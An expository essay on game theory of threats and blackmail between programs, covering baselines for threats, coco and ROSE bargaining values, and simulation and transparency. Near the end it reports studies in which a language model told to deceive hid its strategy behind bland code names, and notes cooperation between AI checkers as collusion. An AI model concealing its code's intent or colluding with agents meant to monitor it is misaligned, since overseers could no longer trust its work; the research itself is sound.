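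The proofs about renegotiation also assume that players choose their programs simultaneously. A Baron who moves first could announce that he will never renegotiate, hoping that the Countess will pay. DiGiovanni reports from unpublished work that the main argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous choice, but has not yet checked this precisely.

### Promises that others can check afterwards

Surrogate goals and renegotiation programs require each side to see how the other makes its decisions, which may be possible for programs but is hard for governments or companies. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore look for improvements that rest on promises an observer can verify from the parties' actions.

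They imagine two countries disputing a newly navigable seaway. Each can send its navy to claim the disputed part or merely announce a claim. The countries agree to write their choices on paper and reveal them simultaneously. They then carry out an agreed lottery over real actions, which depends on what they wrote:

| What the countries write | Payoffs if they really did this | Payoffs from the agreed lottery |
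|---|---|---|
| Both announce | (2, 2) | (3.2, 3.2) |
| First sends its navy, second announces | (5, 0) | (5, 2) |
| First announces, second sends its navy | (0, 5) | (2, 5) |
| Both send their navies | (−10, −10) | (−4, −4) |

Each payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so the new game has the same structure as the old one. (This formula gives −4 for the last row, where Sauerberg and Oesterheld give −5.5. The countries can get −4 by tossing a coin between two announcements and two navies.) If the countries choose on paper as they would have chosen in reality, they do at least as well in every case. Anyone can check afterwards that the countries followed the lottery.

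The extra value comes from the lottery's use of actions that neither country would take on its own. Each could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but a smaller claim always gives it a higher payoff. If both make the larger claim, one by navy and the other by announcement, their payoffs add up to 7, compared with at most 5 if both make smaller claims.

Many games can't be improved this way. In a two-player game, the method always works if every outcome that might occur by default is inefficient, but never works if two of those outcomes are efficient and have different payoffs. The payoffs of efficient outcomes can't change, and the only rule of the form *mv* + *b* that leaves two different payoffs unchanged for a player changes nothing at all. This is the case for the Baron and the Countess if he chooses whether to threaten and she chooses whether to pay. Both (0, 0)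 and (10, −10) are possible and efficient, so this kind of lottery can't help them.

Other promises can sometimes achieve more. If all the players can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, they can find an improvement whenever one of the possible outcomes is inefficient. This resembles a renegotiation program, which reads the default from the code. The players could also promise not to use certain actions, but deciding whether any such promise would be a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for all games.

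Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, let players destroy some of their own payoff or pay each other, depending on what the players wrote. They tested both options on 50,000 random games for each size from three to nine actions per player. Payments made safe Pareto improvements much more common and more valuable, but also tended to make it harder to agree on a particular one, because the players could argue over how to divide the gains.

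Neither addition helps in the Baron's game, but another of their proposals does. The Baron and the Countess write down their choices and sell an outsider a security that pays 200 if he threatens and she refuses. In that case, he doesn't reveal the affair, and each of them pays the outsider 100. Each loses as much as if he had revealed it, so they have the same reasons to avoid a clash as before. If the outsider thinks a clash has a 5 per cent chance and pays 10 for the security, each of them gains 5 whatever happens.

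This assumes that the Baron and the Countess would regard a payment of 100 as equivalent to the scandal. They also have to sell the security before either makes any other commitment, because otherwise they could raise its price by making a clash more likely. If they are already racing to commit, they may have very little time to arrange the sale.

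## What makes a demand a threat rather than an offer

A Countess who refused every proposal of the form "pay me or go without" could never buy bread or hire a lawyer. Her program therefore has to distinguish threats from offers, whether she refuses threats always or only often enough to deter them.

The definition of a threat relies on the idea of harm, which means making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. This definition is incomplete without a baseline, the outcome that would otherwise have occurred. A demand is a threat if the target ends up worse off than the baseline whether or not it complies, and an offer if complying leaves the target better off than the baseline.

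According to Hardin's *Blackmailing for Mutual Good*, the word "blackmail" once meant the tribute that English people living along the Scottish border paid to Scottish chieftains for immunity from raids. A chieftain who took tribute to keep raiders away was selling an ordinary service, unless the raiders were his own, in which case it was extortion. Threats and offers can be hard to tell apart because a farmer might pay the same cattle in either case, and lose the same barn if he refused.

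### A doctor and a poisoner

Suppose the Countess is dying, and a visitor offers her the only cure for 10. Death would be as bad for her as losing 100. The visitor may be a doctor, who has heard that she caught a disease, or a poisoner, who put something in her tea. Her payoffs are:

| | Doctor | Poisoner |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | −10 | −10 |
| She refuses | −100 | −100 |
| The visitor had left her alone | −100 | 0 |

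Only the last row differs. Nesov argues in *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* that this row is hard to use, because once the demand arrives, the outcome it describes is no longer possible. A program that compares only the outcomes still open to it must treat the two visitors alike. If it refuses both, it dies of a curable disease, and if it pays both, it gives people a reason to poison it.

Allowing impossible outcomes as baselines creates another problem, because there are so many to choose from. The Countess could compare her position with one in which a stranger gives her the cure and 1,000 as well, and then even the doctor would be threatening her. Nesov suspects that "blackmail" may name a feeling rather than a property of the situation. One may have this feeling when one's mind has concluded, by a process one can't inspect, that cooperating would be a mistake. "Don't give in to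 blackmail" would then just mean that one should refuse whatever one ought to refuse.

One commenter proposed a test that replaces the baseline with the preferences of the party making the demand. Someone who makes an offer promises to do something he would rather not do, such as parting with his goods, if you comply, while a blackmailer commits to doing something he would rather not do if you *refuse*. The test correctly classifies the Baron as a blackmailer, since he would prefer to stay silent. But it counts the poisoner as a trader if he could sell his antidote elsewhere, because he would then rather keep it than give it away. A follow-up comment points out that the test also classifies any threat to punish a crime as blackmail.

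### Four possible baselines

A natural baseline is what would have happened if the other party had never existed, but it misclassifies some threats as offers. It handles the simple cases correctly. Without the poisoner, the Countess would be well, so his demand is a threat. Without the doctor, she would die, so his demand is an offer. But suppose the doctor cured her last year and now demands 10 for not poisoning her. Without him she would already be dead, and the poison would leave her no worse off than that, so the baseline wrongly counts his demand as an offer. Using what would have happened if the other party had never contacted her also fails, because a poisoner can poison her before he contacts her.

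Another baseline suggested in the discussion is what the other party would have done if he had believed that the target didn't respond to incentives. The poisoner would have had no reason to poison her, while a doctor who works only for money would have stayed at home. This baseline also works in a harder case, in which a man sees a child drowning and will rescue it only if you pay him $1,000. His demand is blackmail if he would have saved the child had he thought you couldn't be induced to pay, but a trade if he cares nothing for the child.

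It is not obvious what an agent that ignores incentives does, since it might hand $1,000 to everyone who asks. A more serious problem is that this baseline depends on what the other party wants, and some agents can change what they want. Suppose the Baron alters his preferences so that a scandal is worth 1 to him instead of −100. If he thought the Countess didn't respond to incentives, he would now reveal the affair for pleasure. Her baseline falls from 0 to −100, and his demand for 10 becomes an offer to keep the affair secret, which leaves both of them better off if she accepts. A program that refuses threats and accepts offers would pay him.

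The commenter who proposed this baseline noticed the problem and suggested going back further. The Baron wouldn't have altered himself unless he had expected the Countess to respond to incentives, so she can disregard the alteration. That seems right, but her program then has to work out how he got his preferences. If an owner wrote the taste for scandal into the Baron's program, she has to work out why, and the Baron's code may not show the reason.

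If a man who likes blowing up cars demands $10,000 to spare yours, most people would call it blackmail, even though he would have blown up the car anyway. Compared with what he would have done without making the demand, he is making an offer. Treating it as an offer may be a better guide to action than calling it blackmail, since his demand is a warning in Schelling's sense.

Philosophers have often looked for the baseline in what is normal or in what people owe one another. In his 1969 essay "Coercion", Robert Nozick compares a proposed act with the normal and expected course of events, where "expected" can mean predicted or morally required. The two can differ, as when an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does him a favour. This is an offer compared with a usual day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick suggests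 using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which here is the one without beatings, so the proposal counts as a threat.

This stops a threatener from making harm routine so that his threats count as offers. But it also classifies some reasonable requests as threats. If a friend has always driven you to work for free and now asks you to share the cost of petrol, you would prefer the normal course of events, in which you ride free. His request then counts as a threat, even though he owes you nothing and you would be foolish to refuse on principle.

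A purely moral baseline avoids this but requires agreement about morality. The libertarian writers Walter Block and David Gordon, whom Econlib quotes, hold that blackmail violates no rights and is an offer to trade commercially. By their standard, the Baron is making an offer rather than a threat. *Coercion, Fraud, and What Is Wrong with Blackmail* (2017) defends the opposite view, that blackmail proposals are coercive. When firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering the public. Two programs with different moral baselines could clash just as two programs with different standards of fairness could.

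The remaining proposal is that a demand is a threat if you want fewer people to make demands like it, and an offer if you want more. Paying blackmailers encourages people to dig up your secrets, while paying bakers encourages them to bake, so you would like the blackmailer to pick someone else but the baker to pick you. This explains why it is useful to refuse blackmailers and self-defeating to refuse bakers. It also deals with the altered Baron, since the Countess doesn't want more people to acquire a taste for scandal. Nesov tentatively gives a similar definition, in which you are being blackmailed if the right response is the one that makes your present situation as improbable as possible, even if it leaves you somewhat worse off.

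But once the Countess has borrowed money, she would prefer that her creditors never ask for it back, so every bill would count as a threat. She can correct this by judging the bill from a time before the loan, when she wanted someone to lend to her and knew that nobody would if they expected her not to repay. Whether a demand counts as a threat then depends on how far back she goes.

Whether a demand is a threat also depends on what the recipient counts as part of it. A commenter mentions nineteenth-century railway companies that fitted third-class carriages with uncomfortable benches so that more people would pay for second class. Passengers wanted more railways but not more uncomfortable benches.

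This last baseline seems to me the best of the four, but the Countess can't apply it before deciding what to do. To find out whether she wants more such demands, she has to work out how other people would respond to each of her possible policies. By then she knows whether to pay, so calling the demand a threat makes no difference. An updateless agent makes this calculation anyway. A program that can't make it needs a shortcut, and an opponent who reads its code can look for threats that the shortcut misclassifies.

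### Letting threats set the terms

Bargaining theory divides the gains from agreement without having to sort demands into threats and offers. These gains are measured relative to the disagreement point, which is what the parties would get if they failed to agree. The disagreement point is also a baseline, but the parties may be able to influence it.

In the mathematician John Nash's 1950 model, the disagreement point is fixed. In 1953, Nash let the players choose it. Each player first commits to a threat, which they will carry out if the negotiations fail, and the bargaining solution then starts from the payoffs that those threats would produce. Suppose the players can pay each other, and that a unit of money is worth the same to both. If *V* is the largest total payoff they can achieve together and the threats would give them *d*₁ and *d*₂, an equal division of the gains gives player 1

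*d*₁ + ½(*V* − *d*₁ − *d*₂) = ½*V* + ½(*d*₁ − *d*₂).

Player 1 therefore wants a threat that makes *d*₁ − *d*₂ as large as possible, and player 2 wants one that makes it as small as possible. A threat that would hurt the player making it is still worthwhile if it would hurt the other player more.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, point out that the main variable-threat theories all agree under these conditions, and they give a direct formula for the result. They call it the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. For player 1 it is

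½ max(*u*₁ + *u*₂) + val(½(*u*₁ − *u*₂)).

The first term is an equal share of the best total. The second is the amount player 1 can guarantee in a contest where player 1 tries to maximise half the difference between the two players' payoffs and player 2 tries to minimise it.

The following table gives that half-difference for the Baron and the Countess, first with the usual payoffs and then with revelation costing him only 20:

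| Outcome | Usual payoffs | Half the difference | Payoffs if revelation costs him 20 | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She pays, he stays silent | (10, −10) | 10 | (10, −10) | 10 |
| She pays, he reveals | (−90, −110) | 10 | (−10, −110) | 50 |
| She refuses, he stays silent | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| She refuses, he reveals | (−100, −100) | 0 | (−20, −100) | 40 |

The best total payoff is 0 in both versions. With the usual payoffs, revelation hurts the Baron and the Countess equally, so it doesn't change the difference between their payoffs. The Countess can hold that difference to 0 by refusing to pay, and the coco value is (0, 0). If revelation lowers the Baron's payoff by only 20, revealing raises half the difference by 40 whatever she does. He threatens to reveal and she threatens to refuse, which makes half the difference 40, so the coco value is (40, −40). He stays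 silent, and she pays him 40, four times what he originally asked for. If the scandal would lower her payoff by 1,000, she would pay 490.

This revives the intuition, which Schelling rejected, that a threat works only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. Schelling was considering a threatener who had already committed himself, whereas the coco value depends on how the commitments available to each player compare. Kalai and Kalai contrast the coco value with an older method that uses each player's minimax payoff. Those payoffs are 0 for the Baron and −100 for the Countess, so the older method gives the Baron 50 even in the original game, as if a scandal would not hurt him.

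Kalai and Kalai show that the coco value is the only solution that satisfies a short list of axioms. One of these, monotonicity in actions, requires that a player never gain by losing an option. Their example is a lawn that two neighbours share. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. Otherwise both get nothing. The coco value is (3, 3), so one waters the lawn and the other pays her 2. If the second neighbour's sprinkler breaks, he might expect her to water the lawn anyway and leave him with 5. But if the solution gave him 5, each neighbour would want to be the first to break their own sprinkler. The coco value still gives each of them 3 after the sprinkler breaks.

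Kalai and Kalai admit that this division looks wrong if the neighbour with the working sprinkler owns the lawn and the other only enjoys looking at it. Charging the second neighbour for the view then seems unfair, and (1, 5) may be more reasonable. The payoffs are the same in both stories, so the formula gives the same division. Who owns the lawn affects what the neighbours owe each other, much as in the moral baseline.

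The coco value is meant mainly for arbitrators, who can use it to select one outcome from the many that folk theorems such as Tennenholtz's allow. The Baron and the Countess could write it into their programs, but only if both accepted it as fair. The Countess has little reason to accept it if the Baron would lose little by causing the scandal.

### Resisting threats with the ROSE value

The coco value rewards people for finding ways to hurt each other more, or with less harm to themselves. According to *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, each side in the contests behind this value maximises its own utility minus the other side's. The ROSE value, which appeared in the same series of posts in 2022, removes the incentive to hurt the other side for its own sake.

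ROSE stands for "random-order surplus extraction". With two players, chance decides who leads. The leader chooses an action, expecting the follower to give whatever reply is best for the follower. The leader then pays the follower just enough to give the reply with the highest total payoff instead, and keeps the rest. Player 1 can extract

*S*₁ = max over *a*₁ of [max over *a*₂ of (*u*₁ + *u*₂) − max over *a*₂ of *u*₂],

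where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the players' actions, which may be random. The follower gets whatever remains of *V*, the best total. Averaged over the two orders, player 1 gets ½*V* + ½(*S*₁ − *S*₂). This resembles the coco value, but it compares what the players could extract from each other instead of how they would fare in a fight.

In the case where the Baron would lose only 20 from revelation, if he leads by staying silent, the best total is 0 and the Countess can get 0 without his help, so he extracts nothing. If he leads by revealing the affair, the best total is −120 and she can still get −100, so he extracts −20. Her loss of 100 cancels out because it lowers both the best total and what she can get without his help by 100. The most she can extract from him is also 0. The ROSE value is therefore (0, 0), however bad the scandal would be for her.

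The harm cancels out only because it happens whatever the Countess does, and a program can make it depend on what she does. If we give the Baron his blackmail tactic as an extra action, her best reply is to pay, which leaves her with −10, while the best total is still 0. He then extracts 10 when he leads and nothing when she leads, so the ROSE value is (5, −5), the same as when a coin toss decides who commits first.

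By the proposal's own account, conditional threats still benefit the threatener, although the benefit depends on what he can get, not on how much harm he can do. This is a serious limitation for program games, where nearly every threat is conditional. A commenter on the proposal describes another candidate that would resist conditional threats too, but says much of the work remains.

Since only the coco value satisfies all of Kalai and Kalai's axioms, a more threat-resistant value must violate at least one. The ROSE value violates monotonicity in actions. With two working sprinklers, the neighbours still get 3 each. If one sprinkler breaks, its owner gets 5 and the other neighbour gets 1. Each neighbour therefore has an incentive to break their own sprinkler, which Kalai and Kalai wanted to avoid.

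Once he is at the Countess's bedside, the coco and ROSE values each assign the same payoff to the doctor as to the poisoner. Suppose he has no other use for the cure. Before any payment, he gets 0 whether or not he hands it over, while she gets 0 if he does and −100 if he doesn't. The coco value awards him 50 in both cases, so the poisoner profits. Under the ROSE value he gets nothing in either case, which leaves the doctor unpaid for his work.

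A commenter raised the same objection using the example of a baker, who under the ROSE value could charge only a cent for bread he had already baked. If he telephones the customer before baking, he can at least recover the cost of his ingredients. The doctor could also recover his costs if the calculation began before he made the cure. For the poisoner, the calculation would have to begin before he reached the tea. Parties using the ROSE value must therefore agree on when their game began, which amounts to choosing a baseline.

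## Whether reading the other program protects the target

Letting agents read each other's programs can deter threats or encourage them, depending on who reads whose code, how much they can see, and what they do with what they find. If the Countess could read her visitor's program, she might find out whether he had poisoned her tea. If the Baron could read hers, he might leave her alone because he saw that she would refuse to pay. But reading the Baron's program also convinces the Countess that his threat is real, and reading hers can show him that she will pay.

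### Paying to look

The programs described so far could usually read each other without reducing their own payoffs. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) instead study games in which only one player can simulate the other. Simulating reduces that player's payoff but reveals exactly what the other will do.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and can let an AI system from a company called Bobble invest it. If the system cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes the resulting $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, Bobble would be too likely to defect, so Alice leaves her money in the bank and neither gains anything.

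Now suppose that Alice can spend $7,000 to simulate the system first, and that it can't tell whether it is being simulated. If Bobble defects with probability *q*, her average gain in thousands of dollars is 25(1 − *q*) − 100*q* from trusting blindly and 25(1 − *q*) − 7 from simulating first. These are equal when *q* is 0.07. If she trusts blindly with probability *t*, Bobble gets 150*t* from defecting and 25 from cooperating, which are equal when *t* is 1/6. In equilibrium, Alice simulates five times in six and Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. The old equilibrium, in which she keeps her money in the bank, remains.

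If the deduction from Alice's payoff for simulating Bobble shrinks, Bobble defects less, but Alice doesn't simulate more often. Her mix of simulating and trusting has to keep Bobble indifferent between its options, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on that deduction. Kovařík and colleagues prove that, outside games with certain ties, a small enough deduction adds an equilibrium that is better for both players whenever the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated.

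### When the reader loses

Threats involve a conflict over who gives way as well as a lack of trust, and there the ability to simulate can hurt the player who has it. Kovařík and colleagues show this with a small game. The reader chooses a row, the other player chooses a column, and the reader's payoff comes first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | (0, 3) | (1, 2) |
| **D** | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |

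Without simulation, the column player chooses L, which gives it 1 more than R whatever the reader does. The reader's best response is D, which gives the reader 2. If the reader is instead certain to simulate the column player and then make the best response, choosing L leads to D and gives the column player 1, while choosing R leads to U and gives it 2. The column player therefore commits to R, and the reader gets only 1.

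If simulation is free but optional, both outcomes are equilibria, because the reader can decline to simulate. If someone pays the reader to simulate, only the second outcome remains. The same thing happens in Chicken and in the threat games that Kovařík and colleagues mention. These games have one equilibrium that favours each player, and subsidising simulation removes the one that favours the reader. This hurts the reader only if the players would otherwise have reached that equilibrium.

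The Baron and the Countess fit this pattern. Suppose the Baron chooses between the blackmail tactic and not-a-word, and the Countess must decide whether to pay without knowing his choice, unless she reads his program. If she is certain to read it and make her best response, he adopts blackmail and she pays. If he is certain to read her program instead, she commits to refusing and he stays silent. Each would prefer the other to be the reader, because the player whose program is read gains Armstrong's epistemic vantage.

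In an intermediate case, the Countess loses a small amount *c* by reading. Suppose she reads with probability *s* and otherwise refuses without looking. Blackmail then earns the Baron 10*s* − 100(1 − *s*) on average, which is 0 when *s* is 10/11. If he blackmails her with probability *b*, she loses 100*b* by refusing blindly and 10*b* + *c* by reading first, which are equal when *b* is *c*/90. With *c* at 0.9, he blackmails her 1 per cent of the time, she loses 1 on average, and he gains nothing. She can still refuse every time without reading, and then he never threatens her. She can also pay every time without reading, but then he has no reason to stop.

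So the Countess can read the Baron's program without encouraging him, as long as she refuses without reading it at least one time in eleven. The same fraction applies to the randomised reply to threats, for the same reason.

These results assume that a player who simulates always makes the best response to what the simulation shows. Kovařík and colleagues say that this assumption limits how widely their results apply. It matters here because a Countess whose policy is to refuse can read the Baron's program as often as she likes without encouraging him.

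### Secrets in the code

Reading the other program can also leave both players worse off. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, two people can start a business that would be worth 100 to each. One of them would protect her profits with a four-letter password. Her partner could try to guess it and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send him to jail. If he can easily simulate her, however, he can learn the password. She expects this and refuses to start the business.

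If a Countess publishes her code to deter blackmail, the code that proves she would refuse may also contain the secret that makes her worth blackmailing. She would do better to reveal only the part that handles threats, but then the Baron has to trust that no other part of her program can override it. Kovařík and colleagues raise the related worry that a party might share fake source code, or change the real code after sharing it.

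### Seeing the odds but not the draw

A simulation may reveal how likely a program is to take each action but not which action it will take, for example because the program uses randomness that nobody else can predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) finds that this can remove the benefits of simulation in a trust game.

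In one example, Alice can lend Bob's robot $100,000. If the robot cooperates, each of them gains $20,000. If it defects, Bob takes her $100,000. Simulating the robot costs her $2,000 and reveals the probability that it will cooperate. Suppose Bob plans to submit a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99 per cent of the time, and she would still lend to it after simulating. He can keep lowering the probability until it reaches 100/120, or about 83 per cent, where her expected gain from lending is zero. But at that point she can't recover the $2,000, so she doesn't simulate. Bob then has no reason to make the robot cooperate, so she doesn't lend.

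Alice does better if she can also trust the robot partially. Suppose partial trust gives her and Bob $10,000 each if the robot cooperates, and moves $25,000 from her to Bob if it defects. Suppose also that the robot can't tell partial trust from full trust. If the chance of cooperation falls below about 88 per cent, Alice prefers partial trust, which is worse for Bob than full trust. He therefore doesn't lower the chance below that point, and full trust is still worth almost $6,000 to her. Both can profit if simulation is cheap enough. An agent that reads the other's program gets more protection from having an acceptable alternative than from the reading alone. The Countess has no such alternative if she can only pay in full or refuse.

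A theorem in the 2024 paper covers games in which the simulated player sees the simulator's choice before acting, as the Baron sees whether the Countess has paid. In these games, simulation that reveals only probabilities never adds an equilibrium better for both players than every equilibrium of the original game. The proof shows how the simulated player can exploit being read. He commits to responding as harshly as possible to every choice except one, and makes that one worth no more to the simulator than what she could guarantee herself, so she has no reason to pay for a simulation.

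The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the Baron, because it excludes responses that are worse for both players than some alternative, and revealing the affair after a refusal is such a response. Allowing that response only strengthens his position, since he can then demand almost 100 instead of 10.

If the Countess can read the probabilities in his code, he can also make a threat that loses him less when she refuses. She pays if she thinks the chance that he will reveal the affair after a refusal is above 10 per cent, so he can commit to revealing it with probability 0.11 instead of 1. A refusal then loses him 11 on average instead of 100. He profits as long as she refuses less than 10 times in 21, or about 48 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent before. To deter him, she has to refuse about five times as often, although she also loses much less on average from each refusal. Without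 access to his code, she might have no way to tell a commitment to reveal 11 per cent of the time from a bluff.

### Hiding among other targets

The Baron may know how the Countess's program responds to threats without knowing how much a scandal would hurt her. Suppose most of his possible targets would lose 100 from a scandal, but a few would lose only 5. Those few would rather accept the scandal than pay 10. The Baron still loses 100 whenever he carries out a threat.

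| Share who would lose only 5 | If he can't tell them apart | If he can tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | He threatens everyone. Most lose 10 and a few lose 5. | He threatens only those who will pay. They lose 10 and the few lose nothing. |
| 20% | He threatens no one, and nobody loses anything. | He threatens only those who will pay. They lose 10 and the rest lose nothing. |

If 5 per cent of targets would refuse to pay, the threatener earns an average of 4.5 per target by threatening everyone. Letting him read their programs spares those who would refuse and hurts nobody else, since he would threaten the others anyway. If 20 per cent would refuse, threatening everyone would lose him an average of 12 per target, so those who would pay are safe unless he can identify them. Reading the programs would let him blackmail that four-fifths. In this second case, his inability to tell targets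 apart protects those who would pay, whereas in Armstrong's argument about crowds it hurt those who refused.

In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed commitment devices that disclose private information only if the other player's device meets certain requirements, and gave conditions under which these devices allow efficient outcomes. The Countess could, for example, disclose how much she fears a scandal only to a program that won't use the information to raise its demand. This could prevent pointless clashes in the first row of the table. In the second row, no target would gain from disclosure, and most have a good reason to withhold the information.

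### A partial view of the other program

Duclaux and colleagues examine cases between complete secrecy and complete transparency. In their model, a program receives a belief instead of the other program's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program the other player might have submitted. They measure transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that the belief removes, from 0 for none to 1 for all.

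Duclaux and colleagues tested eight fixed programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, including DUPOC, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Each program has a level of caution. A program with a caution of 0.8, for example, cooperates only if it is at least 80 per cent sure that its opponent is one it would cooperate with under full transparency. They computed the equilibria for 101 levels of transparency and nine of caution. They also simulated populations in which programs that earned more than average became more common.

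Cooperation appeared abruptly. At a caution of 0.8, when the beliefs reflected how the programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation existed and every simulated population reached it. More cautious programs needed more transparency:

| Caution | Transparency needed for full cooperation (beliefs based on behaviour) |
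|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 1 |

Below the threshold, populations usually ended in mutual defection, though at a few low levels of transparency some cycled without settling. The effect is large, but the thresholds depend on the choice of eight programs and on how the beliefs are built. When beliefs depended on how similar the programs' code was, the threshold at a caution of 0.5 was a transparency of only 0.07. Some outcomes also depend on the assumed answer to the unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If that answer is wrong, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold.

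More cooperation isn't always welcome. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in AI agents that are supposed to check on each other, where mutual cooperation represents collusion.

A theorem in the same work is more informative about blackmail than the simulations are. Suppose each player can switch to a program that takes any action they like without changing what the other program observes. Then, if players don't randomise over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the base game's pure Nash equilibria, meaning those in which players don't randomise over actions. This is because neither program can reward or punish a change it can't detect.

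When the Baron and the Countess choose actions directly rather than through programs, the only Nash equilibrium is that she refuses to pay and he stays silent. Blackmail therefore fails if the Countess can replace a program that pays with one that refuses, without the Baron's program detecting the change. His program has to treat both of hers alike, so if it would have stayed silent when she paid, it also stays silent when she refuses. Hiding her code protects her here, whereas earlier she wanted him to see her refusal.

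The protection is fragile, because a real blackmailer can usually tell whether he has been paid without reading any code. If the base game already lets the Baron respond to the Countess's payment, as Armstrong's four tactics do, then paying a committed blackmailer is a Nash equilibrium of the base game. Duclaux and colleagues prove that such equilibria persist at every level of transparency. Secrecy helps the Countess only if the Baron needs to read her code to find out whether she has complied.

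### Programs that language models write

People chose all the programs above. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) instead asked large language models to read and write programs.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether 12 models could predict what a program would do. They gave the models 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, written in Python, and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

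The models were less accurate on strategies that used chance. This matters for a Countess who pays at random, because she deters the Baron only if he can work out how often she pays. If he misjudges the probability, he may threaten her anyway.

In the main experiment, a model called Kimi-K2 wrote programs for both players in two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid, scoring 1 for each coin they collect and losing 2 whenever the other player takes a coin of their colour. Each pair of players rewrote their programs over ten stages, after seeing the other's previous code and results, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner repeated this ten times. The programs could also read each other's current code while they ran. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some players just to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive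 the other player where it helped.

Players of every kind generally scored best against the cooperative players, which lost only a moderate amount to exploitation. The deceptive players didn't do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average scores to model how a population would evolve. In the Coin Game, players that simply maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperation or deception.

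The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. The players increasingly responded to what had happened in earlier stages. That may be enough when a game repeats, but a target facing a single threat has no earlier stages to respond to.

In the Coin Game, one deceptive player planned in writing to predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply, while making its program look like a simple rule for chasing coins. It also planned to include a decoy function and harmless descriptions that never mentioned simulation. The finished program had no decoy but still hid the prediction behind bland names, where a careful reader could have found it. The Baron could similarly hide an instruction to back down, or the Countess an instruction to pay, and a reader that relied on names and comments would believe in a commitment that didn't exist.

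In a smaller test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked the model DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. Two copies of the model wrote their programs separately, so the code could differ. Over ten runs of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves, and once both had cooperated in one round, they almost always cooperated again in the next. This is encouraging for cooperation between programs that aren't exact copies, though both copies of the model had been asked to aim for it.

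These experiments provide little evidence about extortion. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player always gains by defecting, and in the Coin Game, taking the other player's coin earns a point. A program can therefore punish its opponent in either game without the immediate loss that makes the Baron's threat hard to believe. Testing threats directly would require a game in which punishing hurts the punisher, and experimenters would need to vary how much of the other's program each side can read.

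*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, by Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), also concerns cooperation, but its method bears on commitment. A language model reads the other player's code and writes a program meant to respond to it as well as possible, then improves that program based on how it scores and whether it runs. The players can take turns doing this. Lin and colleagues report that the method works in several coordination games and in a task where players gather food together on a grid.

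In those tasks, both sides usually want a program to adapt to the other player's code, but in the Baron's game this would make the outcome depend on whose program stayed fixed, as it did with Armstrong's two programs.
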